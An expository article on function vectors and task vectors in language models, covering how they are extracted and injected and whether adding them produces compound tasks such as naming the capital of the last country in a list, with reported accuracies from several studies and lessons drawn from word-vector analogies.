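# Adding and Composing Function Vectors to Produce Compound Tasks

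## What a function vector is and what adding one does

A function vector is a list of a few thousand numbers extracted from a language model while it reads worked examples of a task. If a researcher adds those numbers to the model's internal state while it processes a new input without examples, the model tends to perform the task anyway. Two research groups independently published this finding in October 2023. Researchers then asked whether they could combine the vectors of simple tasks, by addition or some other operation, into a vector for a compound task. A compound task, such as giving the capital of the last country in a list, is built from two or more simpler ones.

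### What happens inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, old →", a capable model will continue with "new" or "young". It infers the task from the two examples, without instructions or any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This ability is called in-context learning.

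Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token the model holds a vector called the hidden state, and each layer adds its own output to that vector. At the last token (here the final arrow) the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a component that works on one token at a time and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$th attention head. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes its prediction from the hidden state of the last token after the last layer. So whatever it has gathered from "hot → cold" can only have reached the final arrow through attention heads, and that is where one should look for the task.

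### Extracting the vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a cruder test. They averaged the whole hidden state of the last token over many antonym prompts, at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Then they added this average to the hidden state while GPT-J processed a zero-shot prompt, which contains a query but no examples. The model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The averaged hidden state evidently encoded the task, though presumably along with much else, and the rest of their method isolates the useful part.

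For each task $t$ they collected a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten examples and a query, and recorded every head's average output at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then needed to know which heads matter. For this they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might stand beside "small" and "big" beside "cold". A model reading such a prompt $\tilde{p}$ can no longer work out the task reliably, and the probability it gives to the correct answer $y$ falls. During that run the researchers overwrote the output of a single head with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the probability of $y$ recovered:

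$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ is the probability of $y$, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. A large value means that this head alone restores some of what the shuffling removed. Each head's score is its average CIE over tasks and shuffled prompts (for GPT-J, 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each).

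Few heads score well. Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448, because for most tasks the gains levelled off at about that number. For larger models they kept more: 50 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, and 100 in the 70-billion version. Calling this set $\mathcal{A}$, the function vector of task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of its heads:

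$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, and only the averages differ. The vectors for antonyms and for capital cities are therefore sums over the same ten heads, which makes it at least reasonable to add them to each other. Outputs from different layers can be summed because every layer adds its output to the same running total. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average at its own layer, it worked about as well on most of the tasks they compared.

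In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models rely on these heads in ordinary use, and not only when the heads' outputs are transplanted. They disabled the heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, and accuracy on prompts with ten examples fell sharply. They also disabled induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Many researchers had thought these were the main mechanism of in-context learning. But in models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads, once the heads that belong to both groups were left intact.

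### Injecting it

Injection is the reverse step. While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds the vector to the hidden state of the last token at one layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + v_t$$

Todd and colleagues did this about a third of the way through each model's layers, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J, layer 15 of 44 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. They tested six tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalizing a word, naming a country's capital, translating English to French, changing present tense to past, and changing singular to plural. These are the average accuracies they reported in 2023.

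| Model | Shuffled answers, no vector | Shuffled answers, with vector | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples in its prompt, so the figures are shares of those queries. Removing this filter changed the results little in GPT-J. For answers with several tokens, the test checked only the first token.

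Accuracy also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a task-by-task test on GPT-J, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 83.2% for naming capital cities, 70.5% for capitalizing words, between 44% and 49% for antonyms, plurals and translation into French, and 19.7% for the past tense. A combined vector may therefore do poorly on a compound task only because one of its component vectors was already weak.

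The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x within five tokens in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

Newer models score higher on some tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. It used a different method, which did not select attention heads. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average hidden state on zero-shot prompts from the average on prompts with examples, and reported accuracy at the best layer and scaling. Across models, accuracy ranged from 82% to 98% for past tense and from 85% to 100% for plurals, but never exceeded 39% for reversing the letters of a word. Accuracy at naming a word's category was 90% in base Gemma and 8.5% in base Llama. Accuracy with the vector correlated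 closely with the model's zero-shot accuracy (0.72 to 0.87), which suggests that the vector activates an ability the model already has rather than adding a new one.

### What else comes along with the task

A function vector carries the format of the prompts it was extracted from as well as the task, so adding two function vectors also adds their formats. Small changes in layout do little harm. With 20 other prompt templates, Todd and colleagues still got 40.0% zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J, against 6.2% without the vector. Changing the type of question has a larger effect. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same relation from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found them nearly orthogonal. They then injected antonym vectors into Llama 3.1 70B on the query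 "salty", in a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations. The vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

Written instructions also yield usable vectors, but these rely on a partly different set of attention heads, according to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025).

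There is some evidence that a single function vector is roughly a sum of vectors from individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector for each example in a prompt, mainly in the small model Gemma 2 2B. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the vector of the whole prompt (1 means the same direction), and injecting the sum recovered most of the effect. However, all the examples in such a prompt show the same task, so the result doesn't show what happens when vectors from two different tasks are added.

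### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) appeared as a preprint in October 2023, on the same day as the paper by Todd and colleagues, as the latter note on their project page. Hendel and colleagues did not search for attention heads. They gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query, and copied the last arrow's entire hidden state at one layer, which is the task vector. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The model answered "Yellow", even though this prompt contained no examples.

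Across 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, injecting the vector kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the same models without the vector reached 10–20% accuracy. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy on capital cities was 17% without the vector, 84% with it and 86% with examples in the prompt. For antonyms, the figures were 19%, 74% and 80%. Accuracy was lower for giving the previous letter of the alphabet, at 34% with the vector and 50% with examples. The vector can also override examples. When the prompt showed how to return the last item of a list but the injected vector was for returning the first, the model returned the first item 78% of the time.

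Later experiments use one kind of vector or the other, and the difference affects any arithmetic done with them. A task vector is a complete hidden state, with everything the model had stored at that arrow, and injecting it wipes out what was there before. A function vector contains only the contribution of selected heads, averaged over many prompts, and it leaves the existing state in place. Adding a complete state without removing the old one works badly: in GPT-J, adding the average hidden state at layer 9 raised zero-shot accuracy on the six tasks only from 5.5% to 9.5%. One can still write the replacement as an addition, as Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, do, by defining the task vector as the copied state minus the state it replaces. (In another branch of research "task vector" means a difference between two sets of model weights, which is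 a separate subject.)

### Why the vector does not contain the answer

Todd and colleagues give several reasons to think that a function vector does something other than push the model towards certain words, which would be the simplest explanation of these effects. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, are known to behave in that simpler way. For example, adding one fixed offset can lead from many countries to their capitals. One of the reasons Todd and colleagues give concerns the words that can be read off the function vector itself (see "Whether models represent a compound task as separate parts").

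Another is that injection works in the early and middle layers but collapses about two thirds of the way up. This happens after layer 48 of 80 in the largest Llama 2 and around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion version. If the vector carried the answer, it should work at least as well near the output, where fewer layers can disturb it. Similarly, Nadaf found that the vectors worked best between layers 2 and 8, whereas the correct answer became readable in the hidden state only around layers 28 to 32. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector sets off a nonlinear computation in the layers that follow.

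The term "nonlinear" needs qualifying. Yang and colleagues trained vectors by gradient descent instead of extracting them, and these vectors kept part of their effect when injected in late layers. The collapse is therefore a property of extracted vectors, not of every vector that can induce a task. Yang and colleagues also found that the later layers transform an injected vector in a largely linear way. They rotate a vector injected early towards the words relevant to the task, and mostly just rescale one injected late. This leaves the weaker claim that an extracted vector needs the later layers to process it.

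The argument from cyclic tasks is stronger, because it does not depend on layers at all. Suppose one fixed offset $v$ turned every word into its antonym. Then

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

and adding the two equations gives $2v = 0$. The offset would be zero, and "big" and "small" would be the same vector. Days of the week run into the same trouble after seven steps, since $w + 7v = w$ again forces $v = 0$. It does not help to move the offset to the output and suppose that the vector gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus. If the model by itself merely repeats the query, then turning "big" into "small" requires a larger bonus for "small" than for "big", and the way back requires the opposite.

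Yet function vectors do work on such tasks. Without a vector, GPT-J simply repeated the inputs "Sunday", "December" and "z". With the vector for the next item in a sequence, it answered "Monday", "January" and "a", and with the vector for the previous item, it answered "Saturday", "November" and "y". These are only a few example outputs, but overall accuracy on both tasks also rose well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and in every size of Llama 2.

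The effect depends on the query in non-cyclic tasks too. With the vector for capitals and the query "South Africa", the tokens that gained most were the beginnings of Pretoria, Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, while London, Moscow and Paris gained far less. The vector specifies the task, and the model's later layers compute the answer from the query. So the sum of two function vectors may not make those layers carry out both tasks, or do so in the right order.

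## What it means for task vectors to compose

Whether two vectors can be combined depends partly on what counts as doing both tasks. Researchers have used "compose" for at least five kinds of compound task, and success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the others.

### Five kinds of compound task

| Kind of task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Select an item, then transform it | Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France | Paris (the capital of the last country) |
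| Chain two transformations | hot | froid (the antonym, in French) |
| Satisfy two conditions at once | a red cube | yes (it is red and a cube) |
| Mixture, where either answer is acceptable | hot | cold (the antonym) or chaud (the French word) |
| One rule whose direction depends on the input | a, or A | A, or a |

The list of countries comes from Todd and colleagues. Naming the capital of its last country is technically a chained task $g(f(x))$, in which $f$ picks the last item and $g$ names its capital. But it should be treated separately from other chained tasks, because $f$ only copies a word from the prompt. Todd and colleagues suggest that models may use one mechanism to locate a word and another to transform it, and that the ability to combine some vectors may depend on this separation.

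Giving the French antonym of "hot" involves two tasks, finding the antonym and translating it into French. The intermediate word "cold" isn't in the prompt, so the model must either produce it internally and then translate it, or produce "froid" some other way. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, tried to combine these two tasks in GPT-J.

When a task combines two conditions, neither result feeds into the other, but a model can score well while checking only one of them. Suppose the task is to identify red cubes among equal numbers of red cubes, red balls, blue cubes and blue balls. A model that uses only color answers correctly for every combination except the red balls, so it gets three of the four right.

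In a mixture, the model performs one task or the other on a given input, without composing them. *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a 2024 paper on learning several tasks in superposition, uses prompts that contain two items joined by an @ sign, and one of its tasks is to copy the first item. If some examples in a prompt copied the first item and others the second, either would be a reasonable answer to a new query. Similarly, suppose that adding the antonym vector to the French vector makes the model answer "hot" with "cold" half of the time and "chaud" the other half. The sum preserves both tasks, but the model never answers "froid", which is what composing them would produce.

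The last row of the table is a task from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which also lists the one-way tasks of turning a lowercase letter into a capital and the reverse. In the two-way task, the model should apply only one of these two functions, depending on the input. If the vectors for the two directions differ from some shared part by equal and opposite amounts, adding them cancels what distinguishes them. A vector for the two-way task may still exist, since the antonym vector also works in both directions, but adding the two one-way vectors probably wouldn't produce it.

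### The operations

Most of the operations researchers have tried are weighted sums that differ only in their weights. A plain sum $v_1 + v_2$ gives each vector a weight of 1, and the mean $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_1 + v_2)$, which Postmus and Abreu used, gives each a weight of one half. This difference matters less than it seems to, because Postmus and Abreu also searched for the best factor, between 0.5 and 5, by which to multiply a vector before injecting it, and a factor of 2 turns the mean into the plain sum.

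The parallelogram sum has weights of 1, 1 and −1. Todd and colleagues used it to build a vector for the last country's capital:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

Last-Copy means repeating the last item of a list, First-Capital means naming the capital of the first country, and First-Copy means repeating the first item. The asterisk marks a vector computed without any examples of Last-Capital.

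In a learned weighted sum, the weights come from data. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) does this for spatial relations between objects in images. It takes one pair of objects in an unfamiliar relation, uses that pair to compute a weight for each familiar relation's vector, and applies the weighted sum to other objects. The method needs one example of the compound relation, whereas a parallelogram sum needs none. It also risks overfitting, because with enough vectors, some weighted sum will lie close to almost any target, whether or not the familiar relations are parts of it.

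Matrix methods replace addition with multiplication. Postmus and Abreu used conceptors, which describe the region that a task's hidden states occupy rather than only their average. They stacked the hidden states from many prompts as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computed

$$R = \frac{X^{T}X}{n}, \qquad C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $I$ the identity matrix and $\alpha$ a setting called the aperture. To steer the model they replaced the hidden state $h$ with $\beta C h$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Multiplying by $C$ shrinks $h$ a little in directions where the task's hidden states are large, and a lot in directions where they are small. A direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ in $R$ keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$ of its size. The price is memory, since a conceptor for 4,096 dimensions takes 67 megabytes and a vector only about 16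 kilobytes.

Two conceptors can be joined by an operation named after the logical AND:

$$C_1 \wedge C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

Its effect is easiest to see along a direction that is an eigenvector of both conceptors. If both keep 90% of that direction, their combination keeps about 82%. If one keeps 90% and the other 10%, the combination keeps slightly less than 10%. The operation therefore keeps what the two regions share, but it isn't clear that a chained task needs this. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) has since tested Boolean combinations on two pairs of concepts, chosen because their subspaces overlap to different degrees.

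### When the parallelogram sum is exact

Why should subtracting First-Copy help? Suppose the vector for selecting item $s$ and applying transformation $t$ is a sum of separate parts:

$$v(s,t) = m + a_s + b_t$$

Here $m$ is whatever all the tasks share, such as the format of the prompts, $a_s$ depends only on which item to select, and $b_t$ depends only on what to do with it. Substituting this into the parallelogram sum gives

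$$(m + a_{\text{last}} + b_{\text{copy}}) + (m + a_{\text{first}} + b_{\text{capital}}) - (m + a_{\text{first}} + b_{\text{copy}}) = m + a_{\text{last}} + b_{\text{capital}}$$

The subtraction removes the unwanted parts "first" and "copy" along with the extra $m$. What remains is exactly the vector for Last-Capital.

As a two-dimensional example, let $m = (1,1)$, first $= (-1,0)$, last $= (1,0)$, copy $= (0,-1)$ and capital $= (0,1)$. The table gives the resulting vectors for these values and for a larger shared part.

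| Vector | With $m = (1,1)$ | With $m = (2,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-Copy | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Last-Copy | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| First-Capital | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Last-Capital | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Parallelogram sum | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Last-Copy + First-Capital | (2, 2) | (4, 4) |

The parallelogram sum is right in both columns. The plain sum is also right in the first column, but only by accident, because First-Copy happens to be zero there and subtracting it changes nothing. In general the plain sum is

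$$2m + a_{\text{first}} + a_{\text{last}} + b_{\text{copy}} + b_{\text{capital}}$$

which counts the shared part twice and contains instructions to select both items and to both copy and transform. In this example the opposing parts cancel, so that nothing is left except $2m$. The mean of the two vectors is then $m$ itself, which contains no information about either task.

A weighted sum contains $m$ multiplied by the sum of its weights, which is 1 for the mean and the parallelogram sum and 2 for the plain sum. Doubling $m$ is likely to do the most damage with task vectors, because the replacement state may then be far larger than any the later layers normally receive.

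Another way to deal with $m$ is to estimate it and subtract it from every vector. Postmus and Abreu tried a similar method, called mean-centering, on single tasks. Subtracting the average hidden state over 200 ordinary texts raised GPT-J's accuracy at naming capitals from 32% to 64%. But ordinary texts don't have the question-and-answer format of the prompts, so their average is only part of $m$.

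For the cancellation to work, the Last-Copy and First-Copy vectors must also come from the same kind of prompt. Otherwise, the difference between the prompts stays in the sum. This precaution matters because Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors for one relation were nearly orthogonal across two question formats.

The assumption that the parts are separate may of course be false. Any set of vectors can be written with an additional interaction term $c_{st}$, which depends on the combination of $s$ and $t$:

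$$v(s,t) = m + a_s + b_t + c_{st}$$

Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, work this out for the words "woman", "man", "queen" and "king", where one factor is sex and the other is royalty. The interaction term for "woman" is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(\text{woman} - \text{man} - \text{queen} + \text{king})$$

and it is zero exactly when woman − man equals queen − king, so that the four words form a parallelogram. The same calculation for the four list tasks shows that the parallelogram sum misses the direct vector by four times the interaction term. If that term is $(0.5, 0)$ for Last-Capital and $m = (2,2)$, the direct vector is $(3.5, 3)$ while the parallelogram sum gives $(1.5, 3)$.

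We have no reason to expect the interaction term to vanish by chance. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) shows that vectors decompose in this way only if the difference between any two of them does not depend on the components they share. For example, switching from copying to naming capitals would have to change the vector by the same amount for the first item as for the last. This is a strong restriction. Two positions and nine transformations give 18 vectors, which could span up to 17 dimensions around their mean. Without interaction, they span at most nine.

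Trager and colleagues also prove when such structure must exist in the vectors from which a model directly computes its output probabilities. Roughly, interaction terms in those vectors have no effect if and only if each factor changes the relative probability of any two outputs independently of the other factor. Function vectors enter the model many layers earlier, where the theorem does not apply, so whether they add up in this way has to be tested experimentally.

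### The problem of order

Addition gives the same result in either order, and chaining often does not. Take the plural of "cat" and then its last letter, and the answer is "s". Take the last letter first and then make it plural, and the answer is "ts". Yet

$$v_{\text{plural}} + v_{\text{last letter}} = v_{\text{last letter}} + v_{\text{plural}}$$

so one vector would have to produce both answers from the same query. It can't, whatever the later layers do with it.

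Subtracting a third vector does not help here. The plural vector comes from examples such as "cat → cats", which fit "make it plural, then copy it" just as well as "copy it, then make it plural", so they don't show which step comes first. A parallelogram sum that subtracts the vector for copying is as symmetric as the plain sum. The AND operation on conceptors is symmetric too. The result of multiplying by one conceptor and then the other would generally depend on the order, but Postmus and Abreu did not combine them that way.

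Some pairs of tasks avoid the problem because their order makes no difference. If the last country in a list is France, picking the last country and naming its capital gives "Paris", and so does replacing every country with its capital and picking the last one. Selection by position always commutes with a transformation that works on each item separately, which makes list tasks an unusually favorable case for addition. Antonyms and translation commute for many words; "hot" becomes "froid" through either "cold" or "chaud". For other pairs, the order may or may not matter depending on how the tasks are defined. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) lists capitalization plus swapping two words, and swapping plus capitalization, as separate tasks. The two orders agree if capitalization applies to both words, but if it applied only to the first, "bell ford" would become "ford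 Bell" when capitalized before the swap and "Ford bell" when capitalized after it.

Taking a word's first letter and capitalizing also commute, since "cat" becomes "C" in either order. They would make a simple test of addition, but no published study appears to have added exactly those two vectors. In the best-known experiment, Todd and colleagues treated Capitalize First Letter as a single task with its own examples and vector. They combined that vector in a parallelogram sum with the vectors for copying the first and the last item of a list.

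When two tasks don't commute, adding their vectors may still work for one order if the model carries out the steps in that order by default. An experimenter who tested only that order would conclude that addition works, so experiments should test both orders.

### Lessons from word vectors

Research on word vectors has already shown how easy it is to overestimate this kind of arithmetic. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports that Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a model of analogy in 1973 and found that it worked well for a small set of animal names. The model became popular again forty years later with word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the text around it. In the most famous example, king − man + woman gives a vector close to "queen".

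The sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so the program returns the nearest one, and most studies barred it from returning any of the three words in the question. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) removed this restriction on a standard set of analogies in 14 categories. In 93% of cases, the nearest word was the one to which the offset had been added, the counterpart of "king" in the example. In another 5%, it was the counterpart of "woman". The offset usually moved the vector too little to reach a new word, so the program returned one only because the words in the question were excluded.

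Linzen then tested a baseline with no offset. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbor of the singular was correct 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset, which should lead away from the answer, was still correct 45% of the time. A noun's plural is often its nearest neighbor, so adding almost any small vector to the noun will find it. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) applied an irrelevant offset, from "man" to "woman", and got the correct plural for 76% of the pairs in the plural category. For example, it completed "man is to apple as woman is to" with "apples".

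Offsets do contain some information. In one of Linzen's three sets of word vectors, the standard method averaged 60%, 36 percentage points above the nearest neighbor alone. But the advantage varied widely between categories, and overall accuracy didn't indicate where it was large. A consistent offset should also work equally well when the questions are reversed, yet accuracy on the most common capital cities fell from 90% to 53%. On US cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, though there the reverse question has many possible answers. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, likewise found that the method depends on how similar the vectors already are, and argued against using it as a benchmark.

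The exclusion rule also affected claims about social bias. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) points out that a program that may not repeat an input word cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", even if that word's vector is the closest match.

Some relations don't fit a parallelogram. Chen and colleagues compared the angles between word2vec offsets with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. The two agreed best for pairs such as "soldier" and "gun", but the method failed completely for opposites such as "old" and "young". We would expect this if no fixed offset can turn every word into its antonym.

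Word-vector analogies are solved by picking the word nearest to the sum, so a small error is often harmless. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) explains that an analogy can come out right without the sum landing exactly on the answer. With function vectors, the model's later layers produce the answer, so a small error may be harmless or those layers may amplify it. In both cases, a correct answer does not show that the arithmetic produced it, because something simpler may have been enough.

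### What a convincing test needs

Injecting each component vector alone and scoring it on the compound task is the counterpart of Linzen's nearest-neighbor test. If a composed vector for Last-Capital gets "Paris" from the list that ends in France, the vector for First-Capital might do the same, because the model may tend to use the country closest to the end of the prompt. A model that named the capital of a random country in the list would be right one time in five. With two conditions, as in the example of the cubes and balls, checking only one of them gives 75% accuracy. Scoring only the first token of an answer adds to the problem, because a vector that merely capitalizes will count as having returned the capitalized first letter whenever the capitalized word begins with a one-letter token.

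Testing the direct vector, which is extracted from examples of the compound task itself, separates two explanations for a composed vector's failure. If the direct vector works, the fault lies in how the parts were combined. If it also fails, perhaps no vector injected at that layer can produce the task, and the experiment doesn't test addition. The direct vector's accuracy is not an upper limit, though, since the composed vector was more accurate in some of Todd and colleagues' tasks. Under the additive model the two vectors should be identical, so either there is an interaction term or the examples yielded a poor estimate of the direct vector. Deciding between these requires measuring how far apart the two vectors are, as well as their accuracy.

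Prompting the model with examples of the compound task, without injecting a vector, tests whether it can do the task at all. Nadaf's results suggest that vectors mostly activate abilities a model already has, so if the model also fails with ten worked examples, a composed vector's failure is only weak evidence that the vectors don't compose.

Finally, a sum of unrelated vectors has the same role as the man–woman offset in the apple example. GPT-J often repeats the input when given a bare query, and a vector that contains only the shared part $m$ might be enough to make it answer instead. To test for this, one could replace First-Capital in the parallelogram sum with a vector for translating the first item into French, and still score the answers as capitals. The replacement should have the same length and come from the same kind of prompt, since a random vector would lack $m$ and the original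 sum could outperform it for that reason alone.

The existing experiments include some of these controls. Todd and colleagues compared their parallelogram sums with ordinary prompting and the direct vector, and Postmus and Abreu compared their combinations with a vector and a conceptor computed from the compound task. Neither group reported how the component vectors alone, or a sum of unrelated vectors, scored on the compound tasks.

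## Selecting an item from a list and transforming it

Todd and colleagues published the first test of whether function vectors compose. They gave the model a short list of words and asked it to transform the last one, for example into its plural or its French translation. They tried eight such tasks on GPT-J and on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The composed vector did about as well as the direct vector on every task in the largest model, but in the other two it was sometimes far better and sometimes far worse.

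### How the experiment worked

For each transformation X, Todd and colleagues built a parallelogram sum from the vectors for Last-Copy, First-Copy and First-X, the task of applying X to the first item. They extracted each vector from prompts with ten worked examples, with "Q:" before each list and "A:" before each answer. They then injected the sum into a zero-shot prompt with one list, at the same layer as in their single-task tests. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, this was layer 14 of 40.

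The sum is easier to interpret with its terms in a different order:

$$v^*_{\text{Last-X}} = v_{\text{First-X}} + (v_{\text{Last-Copy}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}})$$

The part in brackets is an offset from "first" to "last", measured on copying. The experiment tests whether this offset still works when the model must also transform the item.

That is a narrower question than whether simple tasks can be added to make a compound one. First-Capital is already a compound task, because the model must pick the first country and then name its capital. The sum therefore starts from a vector that already combines selecting and transforming, and changes only the position of the selected item. A stricter test would combine Last-Copy with a vector for naming capitals taken from single-word examples ("France → Paris"), but Todd and colleagues report no such sum.

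They compared the composed vector with the direct vector and with prompting the model with ten examples. Unlike in their single-task tests, they counted every query, including those the model gets wrong even with examples. As before, they counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct.

The definition of one of the eight tasks, Capitalize First Letter, is unclear. The appendix describes it as returning the same word with its first letter capitalized, which is also how the paper defines Capitalize. They can't be the same task, because Llama 2 70B scores 99% on one list version and 67% on the other when prompted with examples. Most likely, Capitalize First Letter returns only the letter, so "cat" becomes "C". The tokens that Todd and colleagues decoded from its vector were "CN", "DR", "RR" and "Ct", whereas the vector for Capitalize gave whole words such as "Vanilla" and "Actor".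 Yang and colleagues, who reused the data, also describe the task they call Capitalize as giving a word's capitalized first letter. If so, the list version has three steps: find the last word, take its first letter and capitalize it.

### The results in three models

The table gives accuracy in percent for ten-example prompting, the direct vector and the composed vector.

| Task | GPT-J: prompted | GPT-J: direct | GPT-J: composed | 13B: prompted | 13B: direct | 13B: composed | 70B: prompted | 70B: direct | 70B: composed |
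|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-Antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 | 53 | 26 | 17 | 67 | 43 | 47 |
| Last-Capitalize | 91 | 64 | 76 | 94 | 63 | 70 | 99 | 93 | 95 |
| Last-Country-Capital | 32 | 15 | 60 | 86 | 73 | 37 | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| Last-English-French | 45 | 16 | 6 | 75 | 32 | 12 | 84 | 13 | 17 |
| Last-Present-Past | 89 | 18 | 29 | 96 | 22 | 24 | 98 | 93 | 94 |
| Last-Singular-Plural | 90 | 28 | 29 | 89 | 43 | 53 | 98 | 69 | 69 |
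| Last-Capitalize-First-Letter | 75 | 76 | 95 | 85 | 89 | 89 | 67 | 60 | 68 |
| Last-Product-Company | 35 | 30 | 41 | 47 | 44 | 60 | 49 | 34 | 34 |
| Mean | 60 | 31 | 43 | 78 | 49 | 45 | 80 | 62 | 65 |

On average, the composed vector beat the direct vector by about 12 percentage points in GPT-J, lost to it by 4 in Llama 2 13B and beat it by 3 in Llama 2 70B. The average for Llama 2 13B is misleadingly small because large gains and losses on individual tasks cancel. The average absolute difference per task was about 14 points in GPT-J, 13 in Llama 2 13B and only 3 in Llama 2 70B.

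Much of this comes from a single task, naming the capital of the last country in a list. In GPT-J, the composed vector succeeded 60% of the time, against 15% for the direct vector and 32% for prompting. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direct vector did better, with 73% against 37% for the composed one. These gaps are far too large to be noise, since the reported spread was at most 4 points for any figure in the table. Without this task, the average advantage of composition falls to 7 points in GPT-J, and the 4-point deficit in the 13-billion-parameter model becomes a 1-point gain.

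Todd and colleagues conclude in the paper's abstract that function vectors can be summed "to some extent", but they make a stronger claim on their project page, where they write that composition works well "on many tasks". Both descriptions are defensible, because the composed vector was at least as accurate as the direct one in 20 of the 24 cases but was right more than half the time in only 12.

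### When the composed vector does better

How could a vector computed without any examples of the compound task beat one extracted from such examples? A possible reason is that GPT-J barely manages the compound task, so its direct vector is a poor one. Todd and colleagues averaged only over prompts that the model answered correctly, which ought to help, but some correct answers may be lucky. Suppose GPT-J recognizes the rule "capital of the last country" in a share $p$ of prompts, and otherwise names the capital of a random country from a list of five. If it knows all the capitals, its accuracy is

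$$p + \tfrac{1}{5}(1-p) = 0.32$$

which gives $p = 0.15$. More than half of its correct answers would then be guesses, and the average over those prompts would mostly encode "name a capital from the list". The direct vector's 15% is indeed no better than picking a country at random. The vectors for copying and for First-Capital could be cleaner if GPT-J finds those tasks easier, though the paper doesn't report how well it performs them.

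If this explanation held generally, composition should help most where prompting works worst. Prompting scored below 50% in six of the 24 cases, and the composed vector beat it by an average of 11 points in those six and 1 point in the other 18. Without GPT-J's capitals result, the most striking in the table, the 11-point average lead falls to 4, so the explanation fits that result but has little support from the others.

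The composed vector also beat prompting in seven cases, all on capitals, companies or first letters. With five countries to a list, a ten-example prompt puts fifty countries and ten capitals before the query, and any of these may distract the model. With an injected vector, the prompt contains only the query's list. The comparison shows that a vector can do better than ten-example prompting, but it doesn't show that composition adds an ability the model lacked.

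### What the agreement in the largest model means

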